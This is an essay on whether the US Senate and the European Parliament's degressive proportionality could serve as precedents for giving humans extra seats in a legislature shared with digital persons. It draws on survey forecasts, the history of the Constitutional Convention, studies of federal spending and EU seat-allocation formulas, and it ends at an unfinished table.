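# The US Senate and the European Parliament as precedents for over-representing humans among digital persons

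## Why an outnumbered human electorate raises the question of unequal votes

Apportionment is the division of a legislature's seats among units, which may be states, countries, districts or groups. The people in each unit elect the members who fill its seats. Under a proportional rule, a unit with a tenth of the people gets a tenth of the seats, so each member represents about the same number of people. This applies the principle of "one person, one vote", which gives every voter one ballot and every ballot about the same weight.

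Many legislatures depart from equal representation. If a district of 100,000 people and a district of 300,000 elect one member each, everyone still casts a single ballot, but the smaller district has three times as many seats per person. Malapportionment is any division of seats that gives some units more seats per person than others, whether or not there is a good reason for the inequality.

A two-chamber legislature can apply two rules for allocating seats at once, because a bill normally needs the consent of both chambers. In the United States, seats in the House of Representatives follow population, while every state has two seats in the Senate. The European Parliament shares most of its lawmaking with a council of national governments, and within the Parliament small countries have more seats per head than large ones. Both arrangements give some humans extra weight at the expense of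 other humans. The Senate and the European Parliament might also serve as precedents for a legislature that represents digital persons, meaning minds running on computer hardware that count as persons and have a vote. If digital persons came to outnumber humans, the legislature could give humans more than their proportional share of seats, but someone would have to explain why that was fair.

### Copying and political control

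In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider machines that have experiences and desires and can reason and decide for themselves. Because these minds are software, they can be copied exactly and quickly wherever there is hardware to hold them, and manufacturers can keep building hardware as long as the minds' work covers the cost. Their population could therefore grow as much in a fraction of one human lifetime as the human population would in several centuries. A copy of a mature mind could also be ready to vote the same day, whereas human parents wait nine months for a baby, who then takes years to reach voting age.

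Equal votes would then give digital persons control of government. Shulman and Bostrom observe that ordinary democratic principles would entitle a vast digital supermajority to govern, including deciding who owns what and who receives public money. The stakes for humans are high because digital minds may need far less to live on. If both groups received the same basic income and the digital population kept growing, the payment would have to fall below what a human needs to survive.

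Even a digital population too small to outnumber humans could upset an election if a candidate's backers could pay for a million loyal copies the week before polling day. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, tentatively conclude that once someone can mass-produce dependable supporters for any cause they choose, "we must either modify one-person-one-vote democracy or regulate such creation".

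Regulating copying, for instance through permits or a bond that a creator must post for each new mind, would slow the growth of a digital majority but would not help humans who are already in the minority. Shulman and Bostrom also suggest that whoever makes duplicates of themselves might have to share their own voting power with the copies. This would remove the electoral advantage of copying, though each separately designed mind would still bring a new vote. Reserving a share of seats for humans would keep copying from shrinking the human share, but the faction with the most copies would still win among the seats that digital persons fill.

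Shulman and Bostrom propose testing any such measure by asking whether people would endorse it among non-digital minds in similar circumstances. They expect that if humans could spawn duplicates of themselves, constitutions would change so that elections were not decided by who could afford the most "voting-clones". They also warn that privileges for one's own kind have a bad history, and ask whether favouring humans over digital minds would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. This test accounts for much of the appeal of the Senate and the European Parliament as precedents. Both already give some humans more voting weight than others, so a rule modelled on them would at least not be one that humans had invented for use on machines.

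Copying also makes it hard to say how many voters there are. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, point out that one person, one vote presupposes separate persons whom officials can count. An artificial person might split into duplicates, merge them again or restore an earlier version of itself, and they doubt that there is any clear answer to how many persons such a system contains. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *New in Draft*, calls such beings "fission-fusion monsters". The Senate's rule would work even if nobody could count the digital population, because giving each unit equal seats requires only a list of units. The European Parliament's rule would be harder to apply because it scales seats with population.

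### How soon and how many

For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including AI researchers, philosophers, professional forecasters and specialists in digital minds. They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and asked only about minds that can fare well or badly to at least roughly the degree a human can. The median estimates of the chance that such a mind would exist were 20% by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100.

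The median estimate for 2040 was about 50% among both the AI experts and the digital-minds specialists, 35% among philosophers and other academics, and 15% among the professional forecasters, of whom there were only seven. Eight of the 66 people who answered put the chance of anyone ever creating a digital mind below 50%.

Caviola and Saad asked respondents to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. Respondents then estimated how long after that the welfare capacity of all digital minds together, meaning their total capacity for benefit and harm, would match that of a given number of humans.

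| Combined welfare capacity equal to | Median estimate, years after the first digital mind | Mean estimate in years, leaving out answers of "never" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 humans | 1 | 12.9 |
| 1 million humans | 2 | 33.2 |
| 1 billion humans | 5 | 89.2 |
| 1 trillion humans | 10 | 497.6 |

The means are much higher because a few respondents expected growth to take hundreds or even thousands of years. One reason given for expecting fast growth was that training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy, so whoever trained the first digital mind could soon run thousands or millions. Reasons for expecting delay included energy shortages, weak demand and government limits on production.

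These estimates concern welfare, not the number of minds. The survey covers only minds with at least about a human's capacity, so a total equal to a trillion humans implies at most about a trillion minds, and fewer if some have much more capacity than a person. If there were a trillion, and all of them and all of the world's roughly eight billion humans could vote, humans would be 0.8% of the electorate. Caviola and Saad caution that their sample probably over-represents people who think digital minds are likely or important. The forecasts are better evidence that informed people take the scenario seriously than of when it might happen.

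### Who has the vote today

No digital mind has a vote anywhere today, and several American states have legislated against any kind of AI personhood. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Tennessee followed in April 2026 with a law that excludes artificial intelligence and any type of machine from the word "person" in the state's code (FastDemocracy, a bill tracker). A similar proposal in Kentucky was reported in September (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, November 2026) counts at least four states with an explicit prohibition but calls the situation unstable, since Delaware is exploring a form of company run entirely by an AI agent.

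Such a company would have no claim to a vote. The law treats corporations as persons for purposes such as owning property, but *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) argues against giving such artificial persons the vote, because the people who run corporations would gain extra votes.

The case for enfranchising digital minds rests on what those minds are like. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) imagines Emma, an AI system with a mind similar to an ordinary adult's, who is subject to laws and social norms but has no say over them. Her interest in taking part in politics would seem to match anyone else's. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar draw on the philosopher John Rawls, for whom everyone with a sense of justice and a conception of the good counts as a full and equal member of society. They think that today's AI systems do not have both capacities but future ones could,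 and that any that did would have a right to full political enfranchisement. But they doubt that principles designed for humans would suit such persons without changes, which leaves room for a different division of power.

Hoel and Aguirre oppose almost any rights for AI because they think such rights would gradually disempower humans. Readers who agree need not consider over-representing humans, because humans would remain the only voters.

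Caviola and Saad's respondents expected digital minds to claim rights before most citizens supported granting them. Their median estimate was a 70% chance that, ten years after the first digital mind, at least 10,000 digital minds would be consistently claiming rights such as self-ownership, legal personhood or the vote. The median forecast was that 30% of citizens would favour civil rights for them. Humans could therefore be a minority of minds for some time before they became a minority of voters. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues for acting before then, because agreements to share power may be feasible only if people work on them before AI sets off very rapid technological change.

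### Human share, seat share and relative weight

Three quantities describe how far a chamber favours humans. The human share, h, is the fraction of eligible voters who are human. The seat share, s, is the fraction of the chamber's seats that humans fill. The relative weight, w, is the number of seats per human divided by the number of seats per digital person.

Take a chamber of S seats and an electorate of N persons. Humans number hN and fill sS seats, so each has sS/(hN) seats. Each digital person has (1 − s)S/((1 − h)N). Dividing the human figure by the digital one cancels S and N and leaves

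w = [s/(1 − s)] × [(1 − h)/h].

When s equals h, the formula gives w = 1 and the division is proportional. If humans are 1% of persons and hold half the seats, then w = (0.5/0.5) × (0.99/0.01) = 99. With 10 million humans, 990 million digital persons and 100 seats, there would be one seat for every 200,000 humans and one for every 19.8 million digital persons.

Half the seats is a useful benchmark because a group that holds half can block any bill that needs a majority, although it cannot pass one alone. The weight required to reach half rises from 9 when humans are a tenth of the electorate to 999 when they are a thousandth. Even just over a third of the seats, enough to block a measure that needs a two-thirds majority, would require a weight of about 50 when humans are 1% of the electorate.

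### The argument from precedent

The argument connects a problem raised by Shulman and Bostrom to examples from the American constitution and the European treaties. It is a reconstruction, not the stated position of any one author, and it has four premises.

1. Existing chambers weight some people far more than others.
2. This unequal weight is legitimate and not merely tolerated.
3. The reasons that make it legitimate also apply to humans in an electorate with a digital majority.
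4. The weight that humans would need is within what those reasons support.

If all four are true, a legislature could justifiably give humans more than their proportional share of seats. Unequal chambers already exist. In the US Senate, Wyoming has close to seventy times as many seats per resident as California. It is harder to show that such chambers are legitimate. A rule may last for centuries because the people it disadvantages cannot change it, so its age does not show that they accept it.

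The reasons for over-representing small states may not all extend to humans. A state is a territory with its own government. Humans living among digital persons might have neither, in which case a justification based on territory or self-government would not apply to them. A justification based on the danger of permanent domination by a majority might apply to them better than it does to Wyoming. Even a reason that does extend to humans may be too weak to justify the weight their votes would need. The weight of 99 in the example already exceeds the Senate's widest gap, and it would keep rising as the human share fell.

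A precedent also supports extra seats for humans only if the same reasons justify both. Suppose the Senate is legitimate only because the founding states bargained for it, while the best case for extra human seats is the protection of a minority. The Senate would then not support the human case, which would rest on minority protection alone and would be just as strong if the Senate had never existed.

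## Equal seats for unequal populations: the United States Senate

Each of the fifty US states has two senators, whatever its population, and each senator has one vote. The 100 senators serve six-year terms. The 435 seats in the House of Representatives are divided among the states by population, with at least one seat for each state.

A majority of senators can block any bill the House passes. Most bills need more than a majority to pass the Senate, because senators can hold them up with a filibuster, a tactic for prolonging debate, and since 1975 it has normally taken 60 votes to end one. Tucker (2019), in *Fixing the Senate*, lists three powers that the Senate has and the House lacks: trying officials whom the House has impeached, approving treaties by a two-thirds vote, and confirming the president's choices for senior posts, including judges.

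These extra powers matter if the Senate is to serve as a model for protecting humans. A chamber that could only reject bills would let an over-represented group defend itself against new laws. Senators can also join with the president to appoint federal judges, without the consent of the House, where seats are allotted by population.

### The bargain of 1787

Before the Constitution, the thirteen states were loosely united under the Articles of Confederation, and each had one vote in a single-chamber Congress. In 1787 their delegates met in Philadelphia to design a stronger government. The large states wanted representation by population in both chambers of the new legislature. The small states accepted this for the first chamber but insisted on equal votes in the second. According to the National Park Service's summary, they argued that giving Virginia ten votes to Delaware's one would make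 Delaware insignificant and eventually nonexistent.

According to the notes of James Madison, a Virginia delegate, James Wilson of Pennsylvania objected on June 30 that equal votes would let seven states with twenty-four ninetieths of the people overrule the other six. Wilson asked whether the delegates were forming a government "for men, or for the imaginary beings called States". Oliver Ellsworth of Connecticut replied that equal votes gave power to the few "to save them from being destroyed by the many", and compared the second chamber to the British House of Lords. Gunning Bedford of Delaware warned that if the large states dissolved the Confederation, the small ones would find "some foreign ally" to do them justice.

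Madison sided with Wilson but accepted part of Ellsworth's reasoning. He agreed that any distinct interest in danger of attack should have a constitutional means of defence, but denied that the small states were such an interest. The real division, he said, was between North and South, and came mainly from slavery and climate. He had considered a plan under which one chamber would count only free inhabitants and the other would count slaves as if they were free, so that each region would have the advantage in one chamber. Madison was trying to match extra weight to the conflict that made it necessary, as a defender of extra human seats would also have to do. However, his plan would have rewarded slaveholding states for the people they held in bondage.

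On 14 July the delegates rejected a compromise that would have reduced the inequality without ending it. Charles Pinckney of South Carolina proposed a Senate of 36 members, with five for Virginia, four each for Massachusetts and Pennsylvania, and one each for Delaware and Rhode Island. By the 1790 census, this would have given a Delawarean about two and a half times a Virginian's weight in the Senate, compared with nearly thirteen times under equal votes. Madison supported the plan, but Jonathan Dayton of New Jersey answered that the small states "can never give up their equality". The plan lost by six states to four.

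The same day's debate, in Madison's notes for Saturday, July 14, includes an argument about newcomers that is closer to the case of digital persons. Elbridge Gerry of Massachusetts expected settlers to form new states in the west and feared that they would oppress commerce and drain the wealth of the east. He moved that the new states' members in the first chamber should never outnumber those of the original states. Roger Sherman of Connecticut objected that the delegates were providing for their grandchildren, who were as likely to live in the new states as in the old. Gerry's motion, which would have reserved a share of power for the existing population, failed by five states to four, with Pennsylvania divided. Sherman's objection would reassure humans less, since few would expect their grandchildren to be digital persons.

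On 16 July the Convention approved equal votes for the states in the second chamber, as part of a package, by five states to four. Connecticut, New Jersey, Delaware, Maryland and North Carolina voted for it, and Pennsylvania, Virginia, South Carolina and Georgia voted against. The Massachusetts delegation split evenly, and New York's delegates had gone home, as Lloyd notes in *The Three-Fifths Clause Revisited*. In the 1790 census the five states in favour had about 1.19 million people and the four against had about 1.51 million. The equal-vote rule passed because the Convention already gave each state one vote.

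The large states considered holding out after their defeat, but they yielded. According to *James Madison's Notes of the Constitutional Convention*, Edmund Randolph of Virginia asked for an adjournment so that the large states could decide what to do in "the present solemn crisis". John Rutledge of South Carolina saw no point in adjourning, because the small states would not move and the large ones only had to decide whether to yield.

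### Hamilton's attack and Madison's defence

The states then had to ratify the Constitution. Madison, Alexander Hamilton and John Jay wrote the newspaper essays of *The Federalist* to win over New York. Hamilton's *The Federalist 22*, from December 1787, condemned equal state votes in the old Congress. He argued that giving Rhode Island the same weight as Massachusetts contradicted the republican maxim that "the sense of the majority should prevail", and that two thirds of the people would not long let one third manage their interests. He also thought a minority veto was harmful, because when public business has to go forward, a majority that cannot act alone must adopt the minority's terms. He recalled that Delaware and Rhode Island, with about a sixtieth of the people, had several times brought Congress to a halt.

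Hamilton was criticizing a Congress with only one chamber, and he was campaigning for a constitution that kept equal state votes in the Senate. A supporter of the Senate could answer that the House now protected the majority from laws it did not want. That would address Hamilton's complaint about minority rule but not the one about vetoes, because senators from small states could still block the House and bargain over the terms of their consent. Madison had made the same point at the Convention.

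By February 1788 Madison was defending the states' equal representation in the Senate, which he had opposed. *The Federalist 62*, which historians generally attribute to him although Hamilton also claimed it, says it is "superfluous to try by the standard of theory" a rule that everyone knew was a concession. It argues that the small states were unlikely to join a government built on the large states' principles. The large states therefore had to choose between the proposed government and a worse one, and the prudent course was to "embrace the lesser evil".

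He also gave reasons why the concession might do good. Equal votes recognised the sovereignty the states had kept and helped them preserve it. No law could pass without the agreement of a majority of the people's representatives and then a majority of the states' representatives. This would be a useful check if governments tended to legislate too much, but he admitted it could also stop good laws. The special protection for small states, he wrote, would be "more rational" if they had common interests that were in particular danger.

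Madison's defence is awkward for anyone who wants to cite the Senate as a model of fairness, because he presents equal votes as a concession needed to form the union. Whether that concession still binds people who never agreed to it is a separate question. His remark about endangered interests is more promising. Whether or not the small states shared an interest that needed protection, humans outnumbered by digital persons plausibly would, such as keeping a basic income above what a human body needs to survive, and a majority could threaten it.

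### From 13 to 1 to 67 to 1

The first census, which *U.S. Population* reprints, counted 747,610 people in Virginia and 59,094 in Delaware in 1790. Each state had two senators, so a resident of Delaware had 12.7 times the weight of a resident of Virginia in the Senate. The Virginia figure includes 292,627 slaves, who had no vote and did not increase their owners' representation in the Senate. Among free people, the ratio was about 9 to 1.

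California had an estimated 39,355,309 people in July 2025, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *U.S. Population Growth Slows Due to Historic Decline in Net International Migration* (January 2026). Wyoming had 588,753, according to the bureau's state estimates, tabulated by the Rhode Island Department of Labor and Training (2026). California's population was therefore about 66.8 times Wyoming's.

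The gap has both widened and narrowed. Tucker calculates that it reached 172 to 1 in 1900, when Nevada had 42,335 residents and New York had 7.3 million, and then fell to 59 to 1 by 1980 as the West's population grew. It will be 154 to 1 in 2100, between Texas and Vermont, according to one projection. Nobody chose these ratios, which result from where people were born and where they moved, because each state gets two senators regardless of population.

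The 26 least populous states could control the Senate, because they have 52 senators, one more than a majority requires. These states, from Wyoming up to Louisiana, had 59,642,798 residents in 2025, or 17.5% of the 341,091,212 people in the fifty states. That total excludes the District of Columbia, which has no senators.

| Senators needed, if all 100 vote | Smallest states that could supply them | Their share of the population |
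|---|---|---|
| 51, to pass a bill or confirm a judge | 26 | 17.5% |
| 41, to keep up a filibuster | 21 | 11.2% |
| 34, to defeat a treaty | 17 | 7.4% |

These shares count all residents of the states concerned. A candidate needs only about half of a state's votes in a two-way race, so if turnout were the same everywhere, just under 9% of the country's voters could elect a majority of the Senate. In 1790 the seven smallest of the thirteen states had about 27% of the people, almost exactly the 24/90 that Wilson had mentioned to the Convention.

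Real majorities are less lopsided because small states disagree with one another, as the two smallest, Vermont and Wyoming, usually do. Orts (2019), in *Senate Democracy*, calculates that the 50 senators who confirmed Brett Kavanaugh to the Supreme Court in 2018 represented 44% of the population, and that the 54 who confirmed Neil Gorsuch the year before represented 42%. Both shares are below half but well above 17.5%.

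The relative weight of the small states as a group is also far below 67. They hold 52% of the seats with 17.5% of the people, so the formula for w gives (0.52/0.48) × (0.825/0.175), or about 5.1. Someone in the smaller half of the states has about five times the weight of someone in the larger half. The better precedent is 67 if humans resemble Wyoming, a single unit with an unusually small population, and about 5 if they resemble all the small states together, a minority that can outvote the majority.

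### Effects on federal spending

Equal votes could affect spending because a senator who needs support for a bill can win it with less money in a small state. An extra $100 per resident costs about $59 million in Wyoming and $3.9 billion in California, and each state has two votes.

Frances Lee tested whether spending follows this pattern in *Representation and public policy* (1998). She pooled 350 observations of states in different years and compared federal funds per head across several types of domestic programme. Over-represented states tended to receive more, above all from programmes whose money Congress distributes by formula. In *Sizing Up the Senate*, Lee and Oppenheimer (1999) also found that less populous states consistently did better, using seven years of data on programmes that made up 56% of the federal budget. Their index of representation is essentially the average state's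 population divided by the population of the state being measured. On the 2025 estimates, the index would be 11.6 for Wyoming and 0.17 for California.

Atlas and colleagues put the advantage higher in 1995, estimating that unequal representation was worth $1,148 more per person to Wyoming than to California in 1990, equal to about a third of federal spending per person in Wyoming that year.

Larcinese, Rizzo and Testa, in *Why Do Small States Receive More Federal Money* (2013), doubt that estimates of this size measure the Senate's influence. The usual variable, senators per head, is two divided by a state's population, so it also reflects anything else that varies with population, including the higher cost per person of running a road network or an office in a thinly settled place. And if a state's population grows quickly while its grants are slow to adjust, its federal money per head and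 its senators per head both fall, although neither fall caused the other.

Larcinese and colleagues examined federal funding in the 48 contiguous states from 1978 to 2002, separating the effect of a small population from the effect of slow population growth. This substantially reduced the estimated advantage of small states, and they found some evidence of it only in defence spending. Fast-growing states lost money whether they were large or small. The five fastest-growing lost between 1.3% and 5% of their federal funds on average.

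Clemens and Veuger, in *Politics and the Distribution of Federal Funds*, studied four packages of COVID-19 relief for state and local governments. Each additional senator or representative per million residents predicted another $670 of aid per resident. At that rate, Wyoming, with three members of Congress, would have received roughly $2,500 more per resident than California, with 55. Because Congress allocated this money quickly, slow-moving budgets explain the gap less easily than they explain gaps in ordinary grants, though small states may still have had higher costs. According to *Note 33. The Deep Small-State Bias of the U.S. Senate*, in the newsletter stevesnotes, some defenders of the extra money argue that all Americans deserve similar services, which cost more per person where people are few and far apart.

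Small states probably get some extra money because of the Senate, but nobody has established how much. The evidence on votes is more direct.

### Effects on votes and on racial groups

Johnson and Miller, in *The Conservative Policy Bias of US Senate Malapportionment* (2023), asked how Senate votes would have gone if seats had followed population more closely. They kept 100 seats, gave each state one, and divided the other 50 with the formula Congress uses for the House. They then multiplied each senator's vote by half the number of seats the state would have had, so a vote counted double if the state would have had four seats and half if it would have had one.

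They applied these weights to the 804 votes from 1961 to 2019 that the publisher Congressional Quarterly had selected as the most important. The result changed in 138 votes (17.2%). They knew the president's position on 94 of these. The changed results went against the president in 55 of 61 votes under Republican presidents and in the president's favor in 23 of 33 under Democratic presidents.

Appointments show the effect most clearly because the House does not vote on them. Seven of the 36 nominations in the data would have failed, all of them made by Republican presidents. They include Kavanaugh's and that of Clarence Thomas, whom the Senate confirmed to the Supreme Court by 52 votes to 48 but would have rejected by 48 to 52. The Senate would also have had the two-thirds needed to override President George H. W. Bush's veto of the Civil Rights Act of 1990.

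Johnson and Miller acknowledge that senators might have behaved differently under other rules. Parties would have chosen other candidates, and leaders would have brought other bills to a vote. The 804 votes were also unusually contentious, so equal seats must decide a smaller share of all Senate votes. But the imaginary Senate still favours small states, and fully proportional weights would have changed the totals more. The figures are good evidence that equal seats often decide close and important questions. They also suggest that the benefit went largely to one party, which nobody could have intended in 1787.

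Giving every state equal seats also has an unintended racial effect. Johnson and Miller report that 75.4% of Latinos and 64.3% of Black Americans live in the twelve most populous states. The 25 least populous states are 71.5% white, compared with 60.1% of the country. Under their weights, the half of the states with the larger Black shares of population would gain the equivalent of 11 seats, and the half with the larger Latino shares would gain 10. Orts cites research finding that white Americans are the only racial or ethnic group to gain from how the Senate divides its seats.

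Tucker quotes the political scientist Robert Dahl, who counted eight antislavery measures that passed the House between 1800 and 1860 but failed in the Senate. The minority that the Senate protected in those years was the slaveholders. Equal seats help whichever people are numerous in small states, while a vulnerable group spread across large states loses influence. Humans could rely on a Senate-like rule only if they formed a unit of their own or were concentrated in small units.

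### Article V and the admission of new states

The drafters made equal votes in the Senate unusually hard to undo. Under Article V of the Constitution, an amendment ordinarily needs a two-thirds vote in both chambers of Congress and then ratification by three quarters of the states. Thirteen states can therefore block one, and the thirteen smallest had 4.4% of the population in 2025. Article V also forbids any amendment that would take away a state's "equal Suffrage" in the Senate unless that state agrees. This is a strong form of entrenchment, the protection of a rule against change by the ordinary majority or the ordinary amendment procedure.

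Dahl thought reform "virtually impossible". Orts believes Congress could reform the Senate by statute, giving each state at least one senator and allocating the rest by population. He argues that later amendments on voting rights gave Congress the power to protect equal votes. He would extend to the Senate the principle the Supreme Court applied to state legislatures in *Reynolds v. Sims*. He concedes that this goes against the conventional view.

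Article V protects only equality among the states. Read literally, it would allow an amendment giving every state three senators, or one. It also doesn't protect each state's share of the chamber. Delaware had two of the 26 seats once all thirteen original states had joined, and it now has two of 100. Congress did not need Delaware's consent to reduce that share, because it can admit new states by ordinary law. Madison had warned the Convention that the evil of equal votes "would increase with every new State".

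Nevada became a state on 31 October 1864, during the Civil War and eight days before Abraham Lincoln's re-election. The 1860 census had found fewer than 7,000 settlers there, but the Republican Congress wanted another loyal state. Nevada got two senators, the same number as New York, which still had 172 times its population in 1900. Nevada has since grown to about 3.3 million people, and a Nevadan now has about six times a New Yorker's weight in the Senate. An admission that looked indefensible for half a century has become fairly ordinary, though the people it under-represented in the meantime were never compensated.

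In 1889 Congress divided the Dakota Territory in two before admitting it to the Union, which gave its people four senators instead of two. North and South Dakota together had 1,734,452 residents in 2025. West Virginia had slightly more, 1,766,147, but has only two senators.

Reformers have proposed using the same power in the other direction. Orts mentions a suggestion to split California into two or three states, and Tucker would give seats to the District of Columbia, the overseas territories and Native American tribes. None of these proposals would take away any state's equal vote.

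A chamber modeled on the Senate for humans and digital persons would have the same gap. Suppose a constitution created one human unit and one digital unit, gave them equal seats, and forbade any change to that equality without the consent of both. Humans would hold half the chamber, however few they became. But if an ordinary law could divide the digital unit into three, humans would hold only a quarter of the seats, even though every unit still had the same number. To keep their half, humans would also need a veto over the creation of new units.

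## Degressive proportionality in the European Parliament

Every member government of the European Union (EU) can veto the admission of a new country, a power that American states lack over new states. The 27 members range from Malta, with about half a million people, to Germany, with more than 83 million. Each elects members of the European Parliament for five-year terms, and the Parliament shares lawmaking with national ministers in the Council.

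The European Parliament uses degressive proportionality, a rule that gives larger countries at least as many seats as smaller ones, but fewer seats per person. This rule falls between those of the US Senate, where every state has the same number of seats, and the House of Representatives, where states have seats in proportion to their population.

### The limits in Article 14(2)

Article 14(2) of the Treaty on European Union allows the Parliament at most 750 members plus its President. Each country must have between six and 96 seats, and the allocation must be degressively proportional. Parliament proposes how many seats each country gets, and the European Council, made up of national leaders, must approve the full allocation unanimously and with Parliament's consent. The European Council (2023) allocated 720 seats for the 2024-2029 term.

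Every government can block an allocation it dislikes. Changing the limits on seats per country takes a treaty amendment, which every country has to ratify, so Malta's six seats are about as hard to remove as Delaware's two senators.

### How rounding can break the definition

The treaty leaves degressive proportionality undefined. Parliament adopted a definition in 2007, in a resolution named after two of its members, Alain Lamassoure and Adrian Severin. Grimmett (2011), in *European Apportionment via the Cambridge Compromise*, breaks it into two conditions:

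1. A smaller country never has more seats than a larger one.
2. The number of people per seat rises with population, so each member from a larger country represents more people than each member from a smaller one.

Because seats come in whole numbers, it may be impossible to meet both conditions. Suppose two countries, with 1 million and 1.1 million people, share 13 seats. If the smaller country gets six and the larger seven, each member represents about 167,000 people in the smaller country but only 157,000 in the larger. Giving the larger country eight seats widens this gap, and giving the smaller country seven leaves it with more seats than the larger one. An equal split would meet both conditions, but 13 seats can't be divided equally between two countries.

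Grimmett, a Cambridge mathematician, directed a meeting in January 2011 at which seven mathematicians and a political scientist worked on a permanent formula for Parliament's Committee on Constitutional Affairs. They considered a method that would always have met the people-per-seat condition but might have left some seats unallocated. They preferred to fill every seat and relax the condition by applying it to each country's entitlement before rounding. If a formula gives Sweden 18.99 seats, rounded up to 19, the condition applies to 18.99. The European Council's decision now contains this version.

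The change suits a formula that produces fractions, but governments bargain over whole seats, so there are no unrounded numbers to test. Pukelsheim and Grimmett (2024), in *Power Compromise*, add that the official decisions omit population figures, so no one can verify from them that an allocation is degressive. Whether the whole numbers pass the test depends on which population figures are used. On those that Pukelsheim and Grimmett take from the Council's voting rules, the 2024-2029 allocation meets both of the 2007 conditions. On the Eurostat figures used by Müller (2024), in *A permanent system for seat allocation in the EP*, it does not, because Bulgaria, with 6.5 million people, has about 382,000 people per seat, while Denmark, with only 5.9 million, has about 395,000.

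### Why the smallest countries have six seats

In strict proportion, Malta would get 0.84 of a seat in a chamber of 720. The 2007 resolution, which Müller quotes, gave two grounds for a larger number. The first was plurality, meaning that the main currents of political opinion in each country, especially the majority and the opposition, should have members in the Parliament. The second was solidarity, meaning that populous countries accept fewer seats so that less populous ones are better represented.

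Plurality gives the large countries a reason to give up seats, whereas solidarity only describes their willingness to do so. If Malta had one seat, its largest party would probably win it, leaving the opposition unrepresented. With six seats, a party supported by more than a seventh of the voters can count on one under most proportional voting systems. Müller adds that political debate in Europe still takes place mainly within each country, and that members of the Parliament connect it with debate at the European level. They can do so only if each country's main parties have members there.

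This argument supports a minimum number of seats, whatever their share of the chamber. Six members can reflect Malta's political divisions as well in a chamber of 720 as in one of 100, although they are only 0.8% of the larger chamber and could almost never block anything there. Over-representing humans only for the sake of plurality would ensure that human parties had members but would not stop digital persons from outvoting them.

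Plurality does not explain the extra seats of medium-sized countries either. Sweden has 21 seats, but the 17 it would have under strict proportionality would be enough for all its larger parties.

### The 2024-2029 allocation

| Country | Population | Seats | Seats in strict proportion | Weight of one resident (Germany = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 83,203,320 | 96 | 133.9 | 1.0 |
| Poland | 37,654,247 | 53 | 60.6 | 1.2 |
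| Sweden | 10,545,457 | 21 | 17.0 | 1.7 |
| Ireland | 5,060,004 | 14 | 8.1 | 2.4 |
| Malta | 520,971 | 6 | 0.8 | 10.0 |

Dividing the populations in Pukelsheim and Grimmett by the European Council's seat numbers gives 866,701 people per seat in Germany and 86,829 in Malta, a ratio of 9.98. Müller's newer figures give a ratio of 9.72, so a vote in Malta counts nearly ten times as much as one in Germany if turnout is the same.

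Few people have an advantage near that size. Only people in the three countries with the minimum of six seats (Malta, Luxembourg and Cyprus) have more than five times a German's weight, and together they make up less than half a percent of the EU's population. An Estonian has about 4.6 times a German's weight, and a Romanian 1.5 times.

The European Parliament is much less unequal than the US Senate, where the widest gap between states in representation per person is about 67 to 1. The 22 smallest EU countries have 33.9% of the people and 353 seats, eight short of a majority. Their relative weight as a group is (353/367) × (0.661/0.339), or about 1.9, compared with 5.1 for the smaller half of the American states. The five largest countries (Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Poland) hold the other 367 seats, enough to pass a law if all their members agreed.

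Members of the European Parliament seldom vote by country, because they organise themselves by party. Müller cites the legal scholar Jelena von Achenbach, who argues that the Parliament works through political groups that cross national borders and that national interests play little part in its debates. The main effect of the unequal weights is therefore to help parties that are strong in small countries.

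### The Cambridge Compromise

The committee that convened the 2011 meeting wanted to end the "political bartering" over seats. The participants unanimously recommended a formula now known as the Cambridge Compromise. It starts with base seats, which every unit gets equally before population counts for anything. Each country gets five, plus one for every d people. The formula cuts any total above 96 to 96 and rounds fractions up. A country with population p is thus entitled to

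A(p) = min(5 + p/d, 96)

seats before rounding. The divisor d is the same for every country. Raising it reduces the number of seats, so whoever applies the formula adjusts d until the rounded numbers add up to the size of the chamber. Pukelsheim and Grimmett use a divisor of 754,000 for a chamber of 720.

- Malta has 520,971 people, and 520,971/754,000 is 0.69. Adding five base seats gives 5.69, which rounds up to 6.
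- Sweden has 10,545,457 people, which gives 13.99. With the base seats this makes 18.99, or 19 after rounding.
- Germany has 83,203,320 people, which gives 110.35. With the base seats it would have 115.35, and the cap reduces this to 96.

Rounding 5 + x up gives the same result as rounding 6 + x down, unless x is a whole number. In effect, every country gets six seats and one more for each full 754,000 people. The participants also considered six base seats with ordinary rounding, but according to Grimmett, Malta would then have gone from six seats to seven if it had gained only 8,000 people.

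Below the cap, all of a small country's advantage comes from its base seats. The number of people per seat before rounding is p/(5 + p/d), which is small when p is small and approaches d as p grows. Five extra seats matter much more to Malta than to Spain. The meeting's participants saw a parallel with the EU's founding principles, in that the base seats reflect the equality of countries and the remaining seats the equality of citizens. The cap is an exception to this, since a country that has reached 96 seats gets no more as its population grows.

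The formula is easy to explain but would reallocate 33 seats. France would gain 14, Italy nine and Spain seven. Austria and Hungary would lose three each, and most other medium-sized countries would lose one or two. The current allocation, which governments negotiated, favours medium-sized countries more than a formula with five base seats per country would.

### The Power Compromise

The formula that Pukelsheim and Grimmett now prefer stays closer to the bargained numbers. It gives each country four base seats and shrinks the populations before dividing them, by raising each one to a power below 1:

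A(p) = 4 + p^c/d

Here c is 0.8095 and d is 28,321. Raising p to the power c shrinks large populations proportionally more than small ones, because doubling p multiplies p^c by only about 1.75. Germany's 83.2 million people become 2,578,421 "adjusted units", or 3% of the original. Malta's 520,971 become 42,439, or 8%.

- For Malta, 42,439/28,321 is 1.50. Adding the four base seats gives 5.50, which rounds up to 6.
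- Sweden's 484,364 adjusted units give 17.10, so it is entitled to 21.10 seats and gets 22.
- Germany's adjusted units give 91.04. It is entitled to 95.04 seats and gets 96.

The base of four leaves the smallest country with six seats, the power gives Germany, the largest, 96, and the divisor makes the total 720. No separate cap is necessary because the power already keeps Germany within the limit.

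| Seats under | Malta | Sweden | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
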